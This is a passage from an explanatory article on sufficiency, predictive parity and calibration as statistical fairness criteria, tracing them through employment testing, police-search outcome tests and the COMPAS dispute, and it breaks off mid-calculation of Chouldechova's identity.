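# Sufficiency and predictive parity as fairness criteria

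## What sufficiency, predictive parity and calibration require

Sufficiency and predictive parity are statistical criteria for judging whether a prediction, or a decision based on one, treats social groups fairly. A decision rule satisfies sufficiency when people who receive the same decision have the same probability of the outcome in every group. If 90 percent of the men a bank lends to repay their loans, sufficiency requires that 90 percent of the women it lends to repay theirs, and that the men and women it turns down would have repaid at equal rates. Predictive parity usually requires equal rates only among people who receive the positive decision, in this case the loan. Calibration is a closely related property of numerical scores. A score is calibrated when 60 percent of the people who receive a score of 0.6 have the outcome, 20 percent of those who receive 0.2 do, and so on.

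These criteria belong to a larger family of proposed requirements for a fair predictive algorithm. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven. Each requires some quantity, computed from the predictions and the actual outcomes, to be equal across groups. Part of their appeal is that an outsider can check them without seeing how the algorithm works, which is often a trade secret. The idea behind sufficiency and calibration is that a given score or decision should be equally good evidence of the outcome whichever group a person belongs to. Whether fairness requires this has been disputed since before machine learning.

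### Scores, decisions and outcomes

In their review *Algorithmic Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) distinguish between the outcome, the score and the decision, which are easily confused. The outcome is a fact that matters to the decision-maker but is still unknown, such as whether an arrested person would reoffend if released before trial. The score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of that outcome from the available information. The decision is what someone then does, in this case detain or release the person. A threshold rule usually turns the score into a decision by giving the positive decision to everyone whose score is above a cut-off.

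A "prediction" can be a score or a yes-or-no forecast. A forecast is not a decision, and Hedden stresses that people can use a perfectly fair prediction unfairly. But the arithmetic is the same for yes-or-no forecasts and decisions, so the definitions below apply to both.

In this literature, groups are usually defined by categories such as race or sex. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) describe these categories, in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, as socially important and as having been a basis for systematic and unjustified mistreatment in the past. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. Base rates often differ between groups, sometimes because the outcome is more common in one group and sometimes because it is recorded differently. Police records, for instance, show rearrests rather than crimes, so a group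 that the police watch more closely will look more criminal in the data than it is.

### Four rates and their denominators

Crossing the decision with the outcome sorts everybody into four cells.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Positive decision | True positive | False positive |
| Negative decision | False negative | True negative |

Most of the argument over group fairness turns on four rates that come out of this table. What distinguishes them is mainly the denominator.

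- Positive predictive value (PPV) is true positives divided by everyone who receives the positive decision.
- False omission rate (FOR) is false negatives divided by everyone who receives the negative decision.
- False positive rate is false positives divided by everyone who does not have the outcome.
- False negative rate is false negatives divided by everyone who has the outcome.

PPV and FOR are calculated along the rows and measure how often the outcome occurs among cases that received a given decision. The two error rates are calculated down the columns and measure how often the decision was wrong among cases with a given outcome. PPV parity means that PPV is the same in every group, and FOR parity means the same for FOR. A decision that meets both conditions satisfies sufficiency. Separation, also called equalized odds, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates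 across groups. Independence, also called demographic or statistical parity, ignores outcomes and requires the same selection rate in every group, where the selection rate is the share of the group that receives the positive decision.

Each rate has a complement with its own name, as Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) point out in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. One minus PPV is the false discovery rate, and one minus FOR is the negative predictive value (NPV). Groups that have equal rates also have equal complements, so requiring equal NPV is the same as requiring FOR parity.

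The row-based rates are difficult to measure in practice because decisions affect which outcomes are observed. A bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes, so it can calculate the PPV but not the FOR, which depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid. A court sees what released defendants do but not what detained defendants would have done, so it can calculate the FOR but not the PPV. Tests of sufficiency therefore need either data from a period when nobody acted on the score or assumptions about the unobserved outcomes.

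### A worked example

Take two groups of 1,000 defendants each. A score estimates every defendant's probability of reoffending before trial, and it has only two values. In group X, 500 people score 0.6 and 500 score 0.2. In group Y, 250 score 0.6 and 750 score 0.2. The score is calibrated in both groups, so 60 percent of the people at 0.6 reoffend and 20 percent of the people at 0.2 do, whichever group they come from. The court flags everyone above 0.5 for detention. (Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that all the outcomes are known.)

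| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 150 |
| False positives | 200 | 100 |
| False negatives | 100 | 150 |
| True negatives | 400 | 600 |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |
| PPV | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| FOR | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 100/700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 100/400 = 25% | 150/300 = 50% |

PPV and FOR are equal across the two groups, so the decisions satisfy sufficiency. They fail separation, because a member of X who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a member of Y who would not. The rule treats both groups the same, but X has twice as many people above the cut-off and therefore twice as many mistaken flags, among somewhat fewer people who do not reoffend. Apart from degenerate cases, sufficiency and separation conflict whenever base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

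Mitchell and colleagues connect the two kinds of rate with the points of view of the judge and the defendant. The judge has only the score when deciding, so comparing people with the same score or the same decision means comparing people who look alike to the judge. A defendant who would not reoffend is more likely to ask how the court treats others who would not reoffend, which the false positive rate measures.

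Independence fails here as well, and a small identity shows why it had to. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use the fact that a group's base rate is a weighted average of its PPV and its FOR:

base rate = selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × FOR

For X this gives a base rate of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and for Y it gives 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FOR but different base rates, only their selection rates can account for the difference, so a decision-maker who satisfies sufficiency must select from the groups at different rates.

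PPV parity alone is less demanding. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) shows that it can coexist with equal selection rates, provided that the rule has a lower true positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. The true positive rates must be inversely proportional to the base rates, so they differ widely when the base rates are far apart.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait divided by everyone predicted to have it. The denominator should be everyone who does not have the trait. The entry's definition is actually that of the false discovery rate, which in the example is 40 percent in both X (200/500) and Y (100/250), so using it hides the disparity between their false positive rates. Under that definition, equal false positive rates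 would be equivalent to PPV parity, and the two criteria could not conflict.

### Who bears the errors

"Positive" labels one side of the table, whether the decision helps or harms the person. The positive decision is a burden in the detention example but normally a benefit in lending. Even within criminal justice, a high-risk label can lead to either. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) mentions the PCRA, a risk assessment in the US federal courts meant to guide efforts at reducing risk after conviction, so people labeled high-risk may get something closer to help than to punishment.

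This affects who has grounds for complaint. The numbers in the table above could also describe loans, with repayment as the outcome and the loan as the positive decision, although a 60 percent repayment rate would be unrealistically low. In the detention case, errors most directly hurt the false positives, people detained although they would not have reoffended. Group X fares worse, with a false positive rate of 33 percent against 14 percent for group Y. In the loan case, errors most directly hurt the false negatives, people refused although they would have repaid. Group Y fares worse here, with a false negative rate of 50 percent against 25 percent for group X.

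A bank could equally well treat default as the positive outcome and refusal as the positive decision. This swaps false positives with false negatives, which Barocas and colleagues call "a frequent source of terminological confusion". It also swaps PPV parity with FOR parity. The share of defaulters among refused applicants is one minus the share of would-be repayers among them, so FOR parity under the old labels is PPV parity under the new ones. Sufficiency requires both, so it is the same under either labelling. Anyone who defends PPV parity alone has to say which decision counts as positive and why fairness requires parity only for that decision.

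### Why a calibrated score does not guarantee PPV parity

Three conditions that sound alike need separating.

- Group calibration: P(outcome | score = s, group = g) = s, for every score s and every group g in which someone has that score.
- Sufficiency of a score: P(outcome | score = s, group = g) is the same for every such group, whatever its value.
- Sufficiency of a decision: P(outcome | decision, group = g) is the same for every group, for the positive decision and for the negative one.

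Group calibration is stricter than calibration over the whole population. Suppose 100 members of group X and 100 members of group Y all receive a score of 0.5, and 60 people in X and 40 in Y have the outcome. The score matches the outcome rate across all 200 people, but it understates the risk in X and overstates it in Y. Even group calibration describes only frequencies among people with the same score, and Barocas and colleagues warn against reading such a score as the probability for one individual.

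Sufficiency of a score is only slightly weaker than group calibration, and for most purposes the two are interchangeable. If the scores in the worked example had been 0.3 instead of 0.6 and 0.1 instead of 0.2, they would no longer be calibrated, since 60 percent of the people marked 0.3 would reoffend. They would still satisfy sufficiency, because each score would correspond to the same reoffending rate in X as in Y. Barocas and colleagues prove that group calibration implies sufficiency, and that any sufficient score becomes group-calibrated once each value is replaced by the outcome rate among people with that value.

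A score can be calibrated in both groups while the decision based on it violates sufficiency. Suppose that 200 of the 500 flagged members of X in fact have a 90 percent chance of reoffending and now score 0.9, while the other 300 stay at 0.6. The score remains calibrated in both groups, and the court still flags everyone above 0.5, so the same people are flagged. But 180 of the 200 at 0.9 and 180 of the 300 at 0.6 will reoffend, so X's PPV rises to 360/500, or 0.72, while Y's remains 0.6. The decision no longer satisfies PPV parity or sufficiency, although FOR is still 0.2 in both groups.

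With a calibrated score, the PPV of a threshold rule is the average score of the people above the cut-off, and the FOR is the average score of the people below it. Calibration fixes what each score means but does not restrict how many people in each group receive it. As Chouldechova explains, the distribution of scores can differ between groups in ways that make their PPVs unequal. This problem did not arise in the original version of the example because its score had only two values, one on each side of the cut-off. The decision was therefore equivalent to the score, and different scores were not averaged together.

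The difference in base rates is not the cause, even though the change raised X's from 40 to 46 percent. Suppose a third group of 1,000 has 200 people at 0.9, 150 at 0.6 and 650 at 0.2. Its base rate is 40 percent, the same as X's in the original example, but its PPV at the same cut-off is 270/350, or about 0.77, compared with 0.6 for X.

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) prove in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that no single cut-off applied to group-calibrated scores can in general guarantee equal PPV or equal NPV. According to Benger and Ligett, a single cut-off generally violates sufficiency even when the scores are the true probabilities, so better prediction would not fix this. Making the decisions themselves satisfy sufficiency generally requires something more, such as a partly random rule or the option of leaving some cases undecided.

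Predictive parity does not imply sufficiency either. Suppose two scores, 0.6 and 0.7, are above the cut-off, and each group has 100 people at each score. In X, 50 of the people at 0.6 and 70 of those at 0.7 have the outcome; in Y, 70 of the people at 0.6 and 50 of those at 0.7 do. PPV is 0.6 in both groups, but sufficiency fails because people with the same score have different outcome rates in X and Y. An audit would have to check the scores to find this difference, and the decisions to find the gap between 0.72 and 0.6.

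### Inconsistent names

Authors in this field use the same names for different conditions, and the meaning of "predictive parity" varies the most. Chouldechova uses it for PPV parity at a given cut-off, as do Garg and colleagues, and Ruf and Detyniecki in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021). Benger and Ligett use it for PPV and FOR parity together, and mention the rival meaning in a footnote. Canetti and colleagues also use it for the pair, and credit the term to Chouldechova, whose definition covers only PPV. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to mean that people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, which is sufficiency of a score. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) accepts versions for both identical scores and a cut-off. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) treats calibration and predictive parity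 as one criterion.

"Calibration" is used nearly as loosely. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) use the term for any score for which outcomes are independent of group given the score. This is again sufficiency of a score, and it does not require a score of 0.6 to correspond to a 60 percent chance.

| Condition | Other names for it |
|---|---|
| PPV parity | Predictive parity (Chouldechova); equal positive predictive value (Hedden); positive predictive parity (*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*) |
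| FOR parity | Equal negative predictive value (Hedden); negative predictive parity (*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*) |
| Sufficiency of a decision | Predictive parity (Benger and Ligett); overall predictive parity and conditional use accuracy equality (both recorded by Garg and colleagues) |
| Sufficiency of a score | Calibration (Chouldechova; Corbett-Davies and Goel); test-fairness and matching conditional frequencies (both recorded by Garg and colleagues); predictive parity (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) |
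| Group calibration | Calibration within groups (Hedden); groupwise calibration (Canetti and colleagues); well-calibration (recorded by Garg and colleagues) |

Distinguishing these conditions resolves some apparent contradictions in the literature, including one that Baumann and colleagues discuss. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan state that group calibration implies sufficiency, whereas Chouldechova states that a calibrated score can violate predictive parity. Both are right, because the first claim is about the score and the second is about the binary decision made by applying a threshold to it.

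## Employment tests and police searches, 1957 to 2002

Psychologists studying admissions and hiring tests and economists studying discrimination used these criteria decades before machine learning researchers did. The psychologists wanted to know which ways of selecting people are fair, while the economists had the narrower aim of detecting bias in decisions from their outcomes.

### One regression line for every group

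The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that receive federal funds, and people soon asked whether standardized tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as occurring when people with equal probabilities of success in a job have unequal chances of getting it. But nobody can observe an individual's probability of success, so applying the definition requires a statistical model.

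Colleges use admissions tests to predict later performance, such as grade point average, by fitting a regression line that gives the average grade to expect at each score. In *Test Bias*, T. Anne Cleary (1968) of the Educational Testing Service, a test developer, counted a test as biased for members of a group if the predictions from a single line for all groups are consistently too high or too low for them. Under this definition, a test is unbiased when one line fits every group, so that Black and white students with the same score later earn the same grades on average.

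An earlier report, Cleary (1966), had applied the same definition to the SAT at three integrated colleges. The regression lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly at the two colleges in the East. They did differ at the third, in the Southwest, where the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that later, larger studies also found overprediction.

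Cleary's definition is a form of sufficiency because it requires a given score to predict the same performance whichever group a student belongs to. If the outcome is yes or no, such as graduating, the average outcome at each score is the share of students who graduate, so the two conditions are equivalent. For outcomes such as grades, Cleary's condition is weaker because it requires only the average grade at each score to match across groups, while sufficiency requires the whole distribution to match. Hutchinson and Mitchell treat the two as equivalent when scores and grades are normally distributed, but this also requires grades to vary equally around the average at each score in every group.

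When the groups' lines differ, a college that follows Cleary predicts each applicant's grades from their own group's line and admits those with the highest predictions, even if the test cut-offs then differ between groups. The main worry at the time was that minority students would do better than the majority's line predicted. Cole reports in *Bias in Selection* that studies of college admissions very rarely found this. In one of the more common patterns, a single line fit both groups, but the minority group had lower average scores and grades. Such a test is unbiased by Cleary's definition, and most of the 1970s argument was about whether using it was fair.

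### The rival selection rules

One of Cole's hypothetical cases has this pattern. In it, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The minority group averages one standard deviation lower on the test but only half a standard deviation lower on later performance. About 31 percent of minority applicants would succeed if admitted, compared with 50 percent of majority applicants. Cole worked out which applicants each of several rules would select.

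| Rule | What it equalizes | Minority selected | Majority selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Predicted performance at the cut-off | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike (1971) | Number selected divided by number who would succeed | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole (1973) | Share selected among those who would succeed | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington (1971) | Predicted performance at the cut-off, after a chosen bonus for the minority | 20% | 20% |

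Robert Thorndike argued that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test as well as on the test itself. Under his rule, if 50 percent of one group and 80 percent of another would succeed, the institution should select from them in the ratio 50 to 80. One difficulty is that somebody has to define success. *A Note on the Determination of "Acceptable" Performance in Thorndike's Standard* shows that, on the usual assumptions about how scores and performance are distributed, any disparity between the groups can satisfy the rule if the threshold for success is chosen to suit it.

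Nancy Cole took the point of view of applicants who would succeed, and her rule gives them the same chance of selection in every group. In modern terms, it equalizes true positive rates, which is one of the two requirements of separation. Cole objected that Cleary's rule serves the institution and puts the burden of poor predictions on applicants. When a test predicts badly in one group, that group's regression line is flatter, so even its high scorers get middling predictions. In another of Cole's cases, nearly 16 percent of the minority group could succeed, yet Cleary's rule selects none of them.

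The pattern in the table is plausible. In *Test fairness*, Camilli (2006) cites research on cognitive ability tests used in hiring, in which Black and white applicants typically differed by one standard deviation on the test but by only a third of a standard deviation in job performance. Camilli also quotes a finding that between 72 and 88 percent of the minority students whom US law schools would have rejected on numbers alone went on to pass the bar exam.

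Richard Darlington expressed each of the competing ideas as a required correlation between test scores and group membership. Suppose that performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. Cleary's criterion then requires a correlation of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, between group membership and test scores. Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third criterion, which Cole's rule also satisfies, requires 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and a fourth requires zero. The first three agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ in performance. Oddly, under Cleary's criterion, the worse the test predicts, the more strongly its scores must correlate with group membership. Darlington rejected all four as definitions of fairness and proposed that institutions decide openly how much extra weight to give minority applicants, which is the bonus in the table.

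Linn's *Fair Test Use in Selection* (1973) introduced a rule that, unlike these, equalizes predictive value among the people selected. It requires the same share of selected applicants to succeed in every group, which is PPV parity. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that Linn did not advocate the rule.

According to Cole, Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass proposed a different rule from Linn's in 1971. Their rule sets the cut-offs so that the least promising person selected has the same chance of success in every group, while Linn's equalizes the average chance of success among those selected from each group. Some writers nevertheless credit Linn's rule to Einhorn and Bass, including Lewis (1979) in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

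In the case above, Cleary's rule applies the same cut-off to both groups. An applicant exactly at that cut-off has a 66 percent chance of success in either group, which satisfies Einhorn and Bass's rule. It does not satisfy Linn's. More of the majority score far above the cut-off, so on Cole's assumptions about 76 percent of the selected majority applicants would succeed, compared with about 73 percent of the selected minority applicants. Equalizing the two rates would mean raising the cut-off for the minority group and selecting about 3 percent of it instead of 4.5 percent, so in this case PPV parity treats the lower-scoring group more harshly than a single cut-off does.

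### How the testing debate ended

In 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to the subject, with a long lead article by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick. They criticized the rules of Thorndike, Cole and Linn as internally inconsistent. Each rule is defined by successes and selections, but applying the same reasoning to failures and rejections gives different cut-offs. The mirror image of Linn's rule, for example, requires equal failure rates among rejected applicants, which is FOR parity. In Cole's example no pair of cut-offs that fills the 100 places can achieve this, because at least 41 percent of the rejected majority applicants would have succeeded, compared with at most 31 percent of the rejected minority applicants. The criticism does not apply to Cleary's rule or to that of Einhorn and Bass, since requiring at least a 70 percent chance of success is the same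 as allowing at most a 30 percent risk of failure.

Petersen and Novick considered requiring both equal PPV and equal negative predictive value, which together amount to sufficiency of the decision. They also considered the pair of conditions that make up separation. They recommended neither pair because they thought both require unusual circumstances. (Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this argument wrongly assumes separation requires equal base rates.) Petersen and Novick instead proposed assigning a value to each of the four possible results, the true and false positives and negatives, and choosing the cut-offs with the highest expected value. An institution could then openly give extra value to reducing disadvantage. Camilli points out that the method is hard to apply when people disagree about the values.

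Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately afterwards. By then several leading researchers, including Thorndike and Linn, were saying that each rule involved a value judgment that statistics could not settle. Something close to Cleary's definition survived in practice. The US government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection called a procedure unfair if members of one group did better or worse on the job, relative to their scores, than members of other groups. Lewis, who had to apply those guidelines to the training of air traffic controllers, simulated the rules of Thorndike, Cole and Linn and found no compelling statistical reason to prefer any of them.

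### Discrimination as a departure from the decision-maker's goal

Economists arrived at PPV parity differently, through a theory of discrimination. In work first published in 1957, Gary Becker treated discrimination as a preference that decision-makers indulge even though it hinders their other goals. A lender who dislikes a minority group but otherwise cares only about profit will refuse some members of that group who would have been profitable customers.

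Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, explains how a statistical test follows from this idea, then uses the connection to criticize PPV parity. Suppose an employer sees certain features of each candidate and wants to hire everyone whose expected productivity exceeds the wage. The employer hires some candidates with features *x′* but rejects some with features *x*, who have higher expected productivity. Replacing one of those hired with one of those rejected would raise profits, so the employer is not maximizing them. If *x* and *x′* differ only in group membership, the employer is treating one group worse at a cost to the business, which is discrimination in Becker's sense.

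An outside investigator usually cannot make this comparison, because the employer sees more than the records show. The derivation therefore adds a strong assumption, that employers observe nothing about candidates except their group. If an employer who hires from both groups is maximizing profits, the people hired must then be equally productive on average:

E[productivity | hired, group 1] = E[productivity | hired, group 0]

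With a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a loan is repaid or a search finds drugs, this equation is PPV parity.

John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd (2001) applied the condition to police searches of vehicles. Their hit-rate test compares the share of searches that find contraband in each group. A lower hit rate suggests bias against a group, because officers seem to be searching its members on weaker evidence. A loan is a benefit rather than a burden, so in lending a higher repayment rate suggests that the lender demands more of the group.

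They modeled drivers and officers as responding to each other, and they allowed officers to see more than a driver's race. Drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of a search, and officers weigh the value of a find against the drawbacks of searching. If one kind of driver carried more often than the rest, officers would search that kind more, and those drivers would carry less. In equilibrium, every kind of driver whom officers sometimes search carries at the rate that just makes a search worthwhile. A group's hit rate then equals the cut-off that officers apply to it, so groups with different hit rates face different cut-offs. Critics replied that this result requires drivers to act rationally and know exactly how likely a search is.

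PPV parity has a different role here than in Linn's rule. In Becker's account, the wrong is applying a different standard to each group, and unequal hit rates matter only as evidence of it. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), tests of this kind have become among the most popular ways to look for discrimination.

### Infra-marginality

Ian Ayres raised the main objection in 2002. Becker's theory is about the marginal case, the driver whom an officer only just decides to search. But a hit rate is an average over everyone searched, including drivers far above the cut-off.

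Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a simple example. White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and officers can easily tell which. Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10 percent, whatever their race. Their searches find contraband 75 percent of the time for white drivers and 50 percent for Black drivers. The hit-rate test therefore indicates bias against Black drivers, although officers apply the same cut-off to everyone.

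The test can also miss real bias. If the officers lowered the cut-off for Black drivers to 2 percent and raised it for white drivers to 70 percent, they would search exactly the same people, and neither hit rate would change. And if the risky drivers in both groups had a 75 percent chance, the two hit rates would be equal under those very different cut-offs. (Hedden would later use an example with coins to press a related point against PPV parity as a requirement of fairness.)

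Comparing search rates as well as hit rates does not solve the problem. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71 percent of "red" drivers with a hit rate of 39 percent, and 64 percent of "blue" drivers with a hit rate of 44 percent. In the first, the risk cut-off for a search is 30 percent for red drivers and 35 percent for blue drivers, so officers discriminate against red drivers. In the second, it is 30 percent for red drivers and 25 percent for blue drivers, so they discriminate against blue drivers. The observed rates are the same because risk varies more among blue drivers in the second situation, which makes the guilty easier to tell from the innocent. Such differences could easily arise in practice. For instance, innocent members of a group that expects harassment may behave nervously and so look more like the guilty.

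### Estimating the cut-offs themselves

Simoiu and colleagues proposed the threshold test to address this problem. It assumes that each stopped driver has some probability of carrying contraband, drawn from a distribution specific to the driver's race and the police department, and that officers search when this probability exceeds a cut-off that can also differ by race and department. The model estimates the distributions and cut-offs together.

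Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the average risk, its spread and the cut-off) but only two observed rates, for searches and for hits. The researchers reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that risk depends on a race component and a department component that combine in the same way everywhere. For four racial groups and 100 departments, this leaves 606 quantities to estimate from 800 observed rates.

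They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated cut-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers were close, but the estimated cut-off for Black drivers was less than half that for white drivers. The hit rate for Asian drivers suggested bias, but their cut-off was about the same as for white drivers. Within individual departments, the hit-rate test's results for Black drivers were mixed, while the threshold test found lower cut-offs for them in almost every department.

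In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test give opposite results. Searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers, 16 percent against 13 percent, which would mean bias against whites under the outcome test. The threshold test estimates that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband reached 6 percent, but white drivers only when it reached 9 percent, which would mean bias against Black drivers. It also estimates that a larger share of Black drivers were at high risk of carrying contraband, which raised the average success rate for searches of Black drivers. This is plausible because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search based on an officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches often succeed.

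The North Carolina result is good evidence that infra-marginality can mislead in practice, but it depends partly on the model's assumptions about how risk is distributed, because search and hit rates alone are compatible with opposite conclusions. The model reproduced the observed rates closely, and the gap between the cut-offs persisted in simulations where officers varied their cut-off from stop to stop. A gap could still arise without racial bias if, say, officers searched more readily at night and stopped more Black drivers then. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) offers a version of the test that runs more than a hundred times faster, but *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) observes that the test still requires considerable statistical knowledge, which has discouraged practitioners from adopting it.

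## The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility theorems, 2016 and 2017

The conflict between equal predictive value and equal error rates, which Petersen and Novick had touched on in 1976, became a public controversy forty years later. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, charged that COMPAS, a widely used crime-prediction tool sold by the company Northpointe, was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe and a group of criminologists replied that it was fair. The two sides analyzed the same data and mostly agreed on the numbers but judged them by different criteria. Within a year, several researchers had proved that no imperfect tool could satisfy both sides' criteria when reoffending rates differ between groups.

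### ProPublica's charge

COMPAS produces risk scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains how the reporters tested it. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county uses the score mainly to decide whom to release. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

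To compare errors, ProPublica used the 7,214 people with two years of records and counted any medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction of reoffending. According to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones. The table gives the results for Black and white defendants. ProPublica published the error rates and PPVs, and the other rates are calculated from its counts.

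| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (score of 5 or more) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| FOR | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its case mainly on error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to be labeled low risk.

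### The defense

Northpointe published a critique of ProPublica's analysis. As Chouldechova recounts, the company argued that PPV parity was the right test and that COMPAS passed it. It also accused ProPublica of neglecting base rates and of confusing the false positive rate with the false discovery rate (one minus PPV). The false discovery rate was 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants.

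In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended COMPAS on the grounds that it was calibrated. They objected that ProPublica had ignored the testing profession's established standards for detecting bias, which require comparing the regression lines for each group. This is essentially Cleary's method with rearrests in place of grades. Among 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data, neither the slope nor the intercept differed significantly by race. They concluded that a given score "translates into roughly the same likelihood of recidivism" for both groups. However, their regressions also included age and sex, so they tested whether race adds information once a defendant's score, age and sex are known, which is not quite the same as testing calibration by race.

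Flores and colleagues also objected to the sample and the cut-off. Northpointe had developed the recidivism scale for people under supervision after conviction, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a reasonable complaint about Broward County's use of the tool, but it does not remove the disparity in the county's scores. The objection to the cut-off was that ProPublica had merged the upper two of COMPAS's three risk categories. The reanalysis by Flores and colleagues shows that this choice did not create the disparity. When only scores of 8 or more count as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rate is 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, an even larger ratio than with the merged categories. The false negative rates are 62 percent for Black defendants and 80 percent for white defendants.

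### Whether COMPAS satisfied sufficiency

Sufficiency requires FOR parity as well as PPV parity, and COMPAS came near only to PPV parity. Among defendants labeled low-risk, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants reoffended. Chance could plausibly explain the PPV gap in ProPublica's table, since samples of this size would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty even if the true rates were equal. With equal true rates, a FOR gap as large as the one in the table would occur less than one time in a thousand. In the data of Flores and colleagues, raising the cut-off to 8 narrows the PPV gap, to 75 versus 73 percent, but widens the FOR gap, to 44 versus 35 percent.

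The FOR gap is compatible with a calibrated score. White defendants' scores clustered at the low end of the scale while Black defendants' scores spread fairly evenly across it, so the Black defendants below the cut-off had higher scores on average. Chouldechova compared reoffending rates at each score and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race. It also had PPV parity, within the margin of error, at ProPublica's cut-off and every higher one.

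*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in constructing the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The mistake distorts PPV and FOR but has little effect on false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's error rates are more reliable than its predictive values. The data also record arrests rather than offenses, which affects every criterion. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in 2015.

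In a general reply to Northpointe, ProPublica quoted the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who argued that due process exists to prevent false accusations, which is a reason to prioritize the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* (2016) also relied on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags divided by the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher-risk score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. This inference is mistaken because a likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending, and Black defendants in the sample had higher odds to begin with. ProPublica's own PPVs were higher for Black defendants than for white defendants.

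### Chouldechova's identity

The connection between starting odds, error rates and PPV is exact, and it explains the whole dispute. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The tool flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people who reoffend and N × (1 − p) × FPR people who do not, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

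(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and solving for the false positive rate gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the right-hand side differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. For example, groups X and Y from the worked example both have a PPV of 0.6, so the middle factor is 2/3 for each. Their base rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the first factor is 2/3 for X and 3/7 for Y.

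- Group X: FPR = 2/3 × 2/3 × 0.75 = 33%
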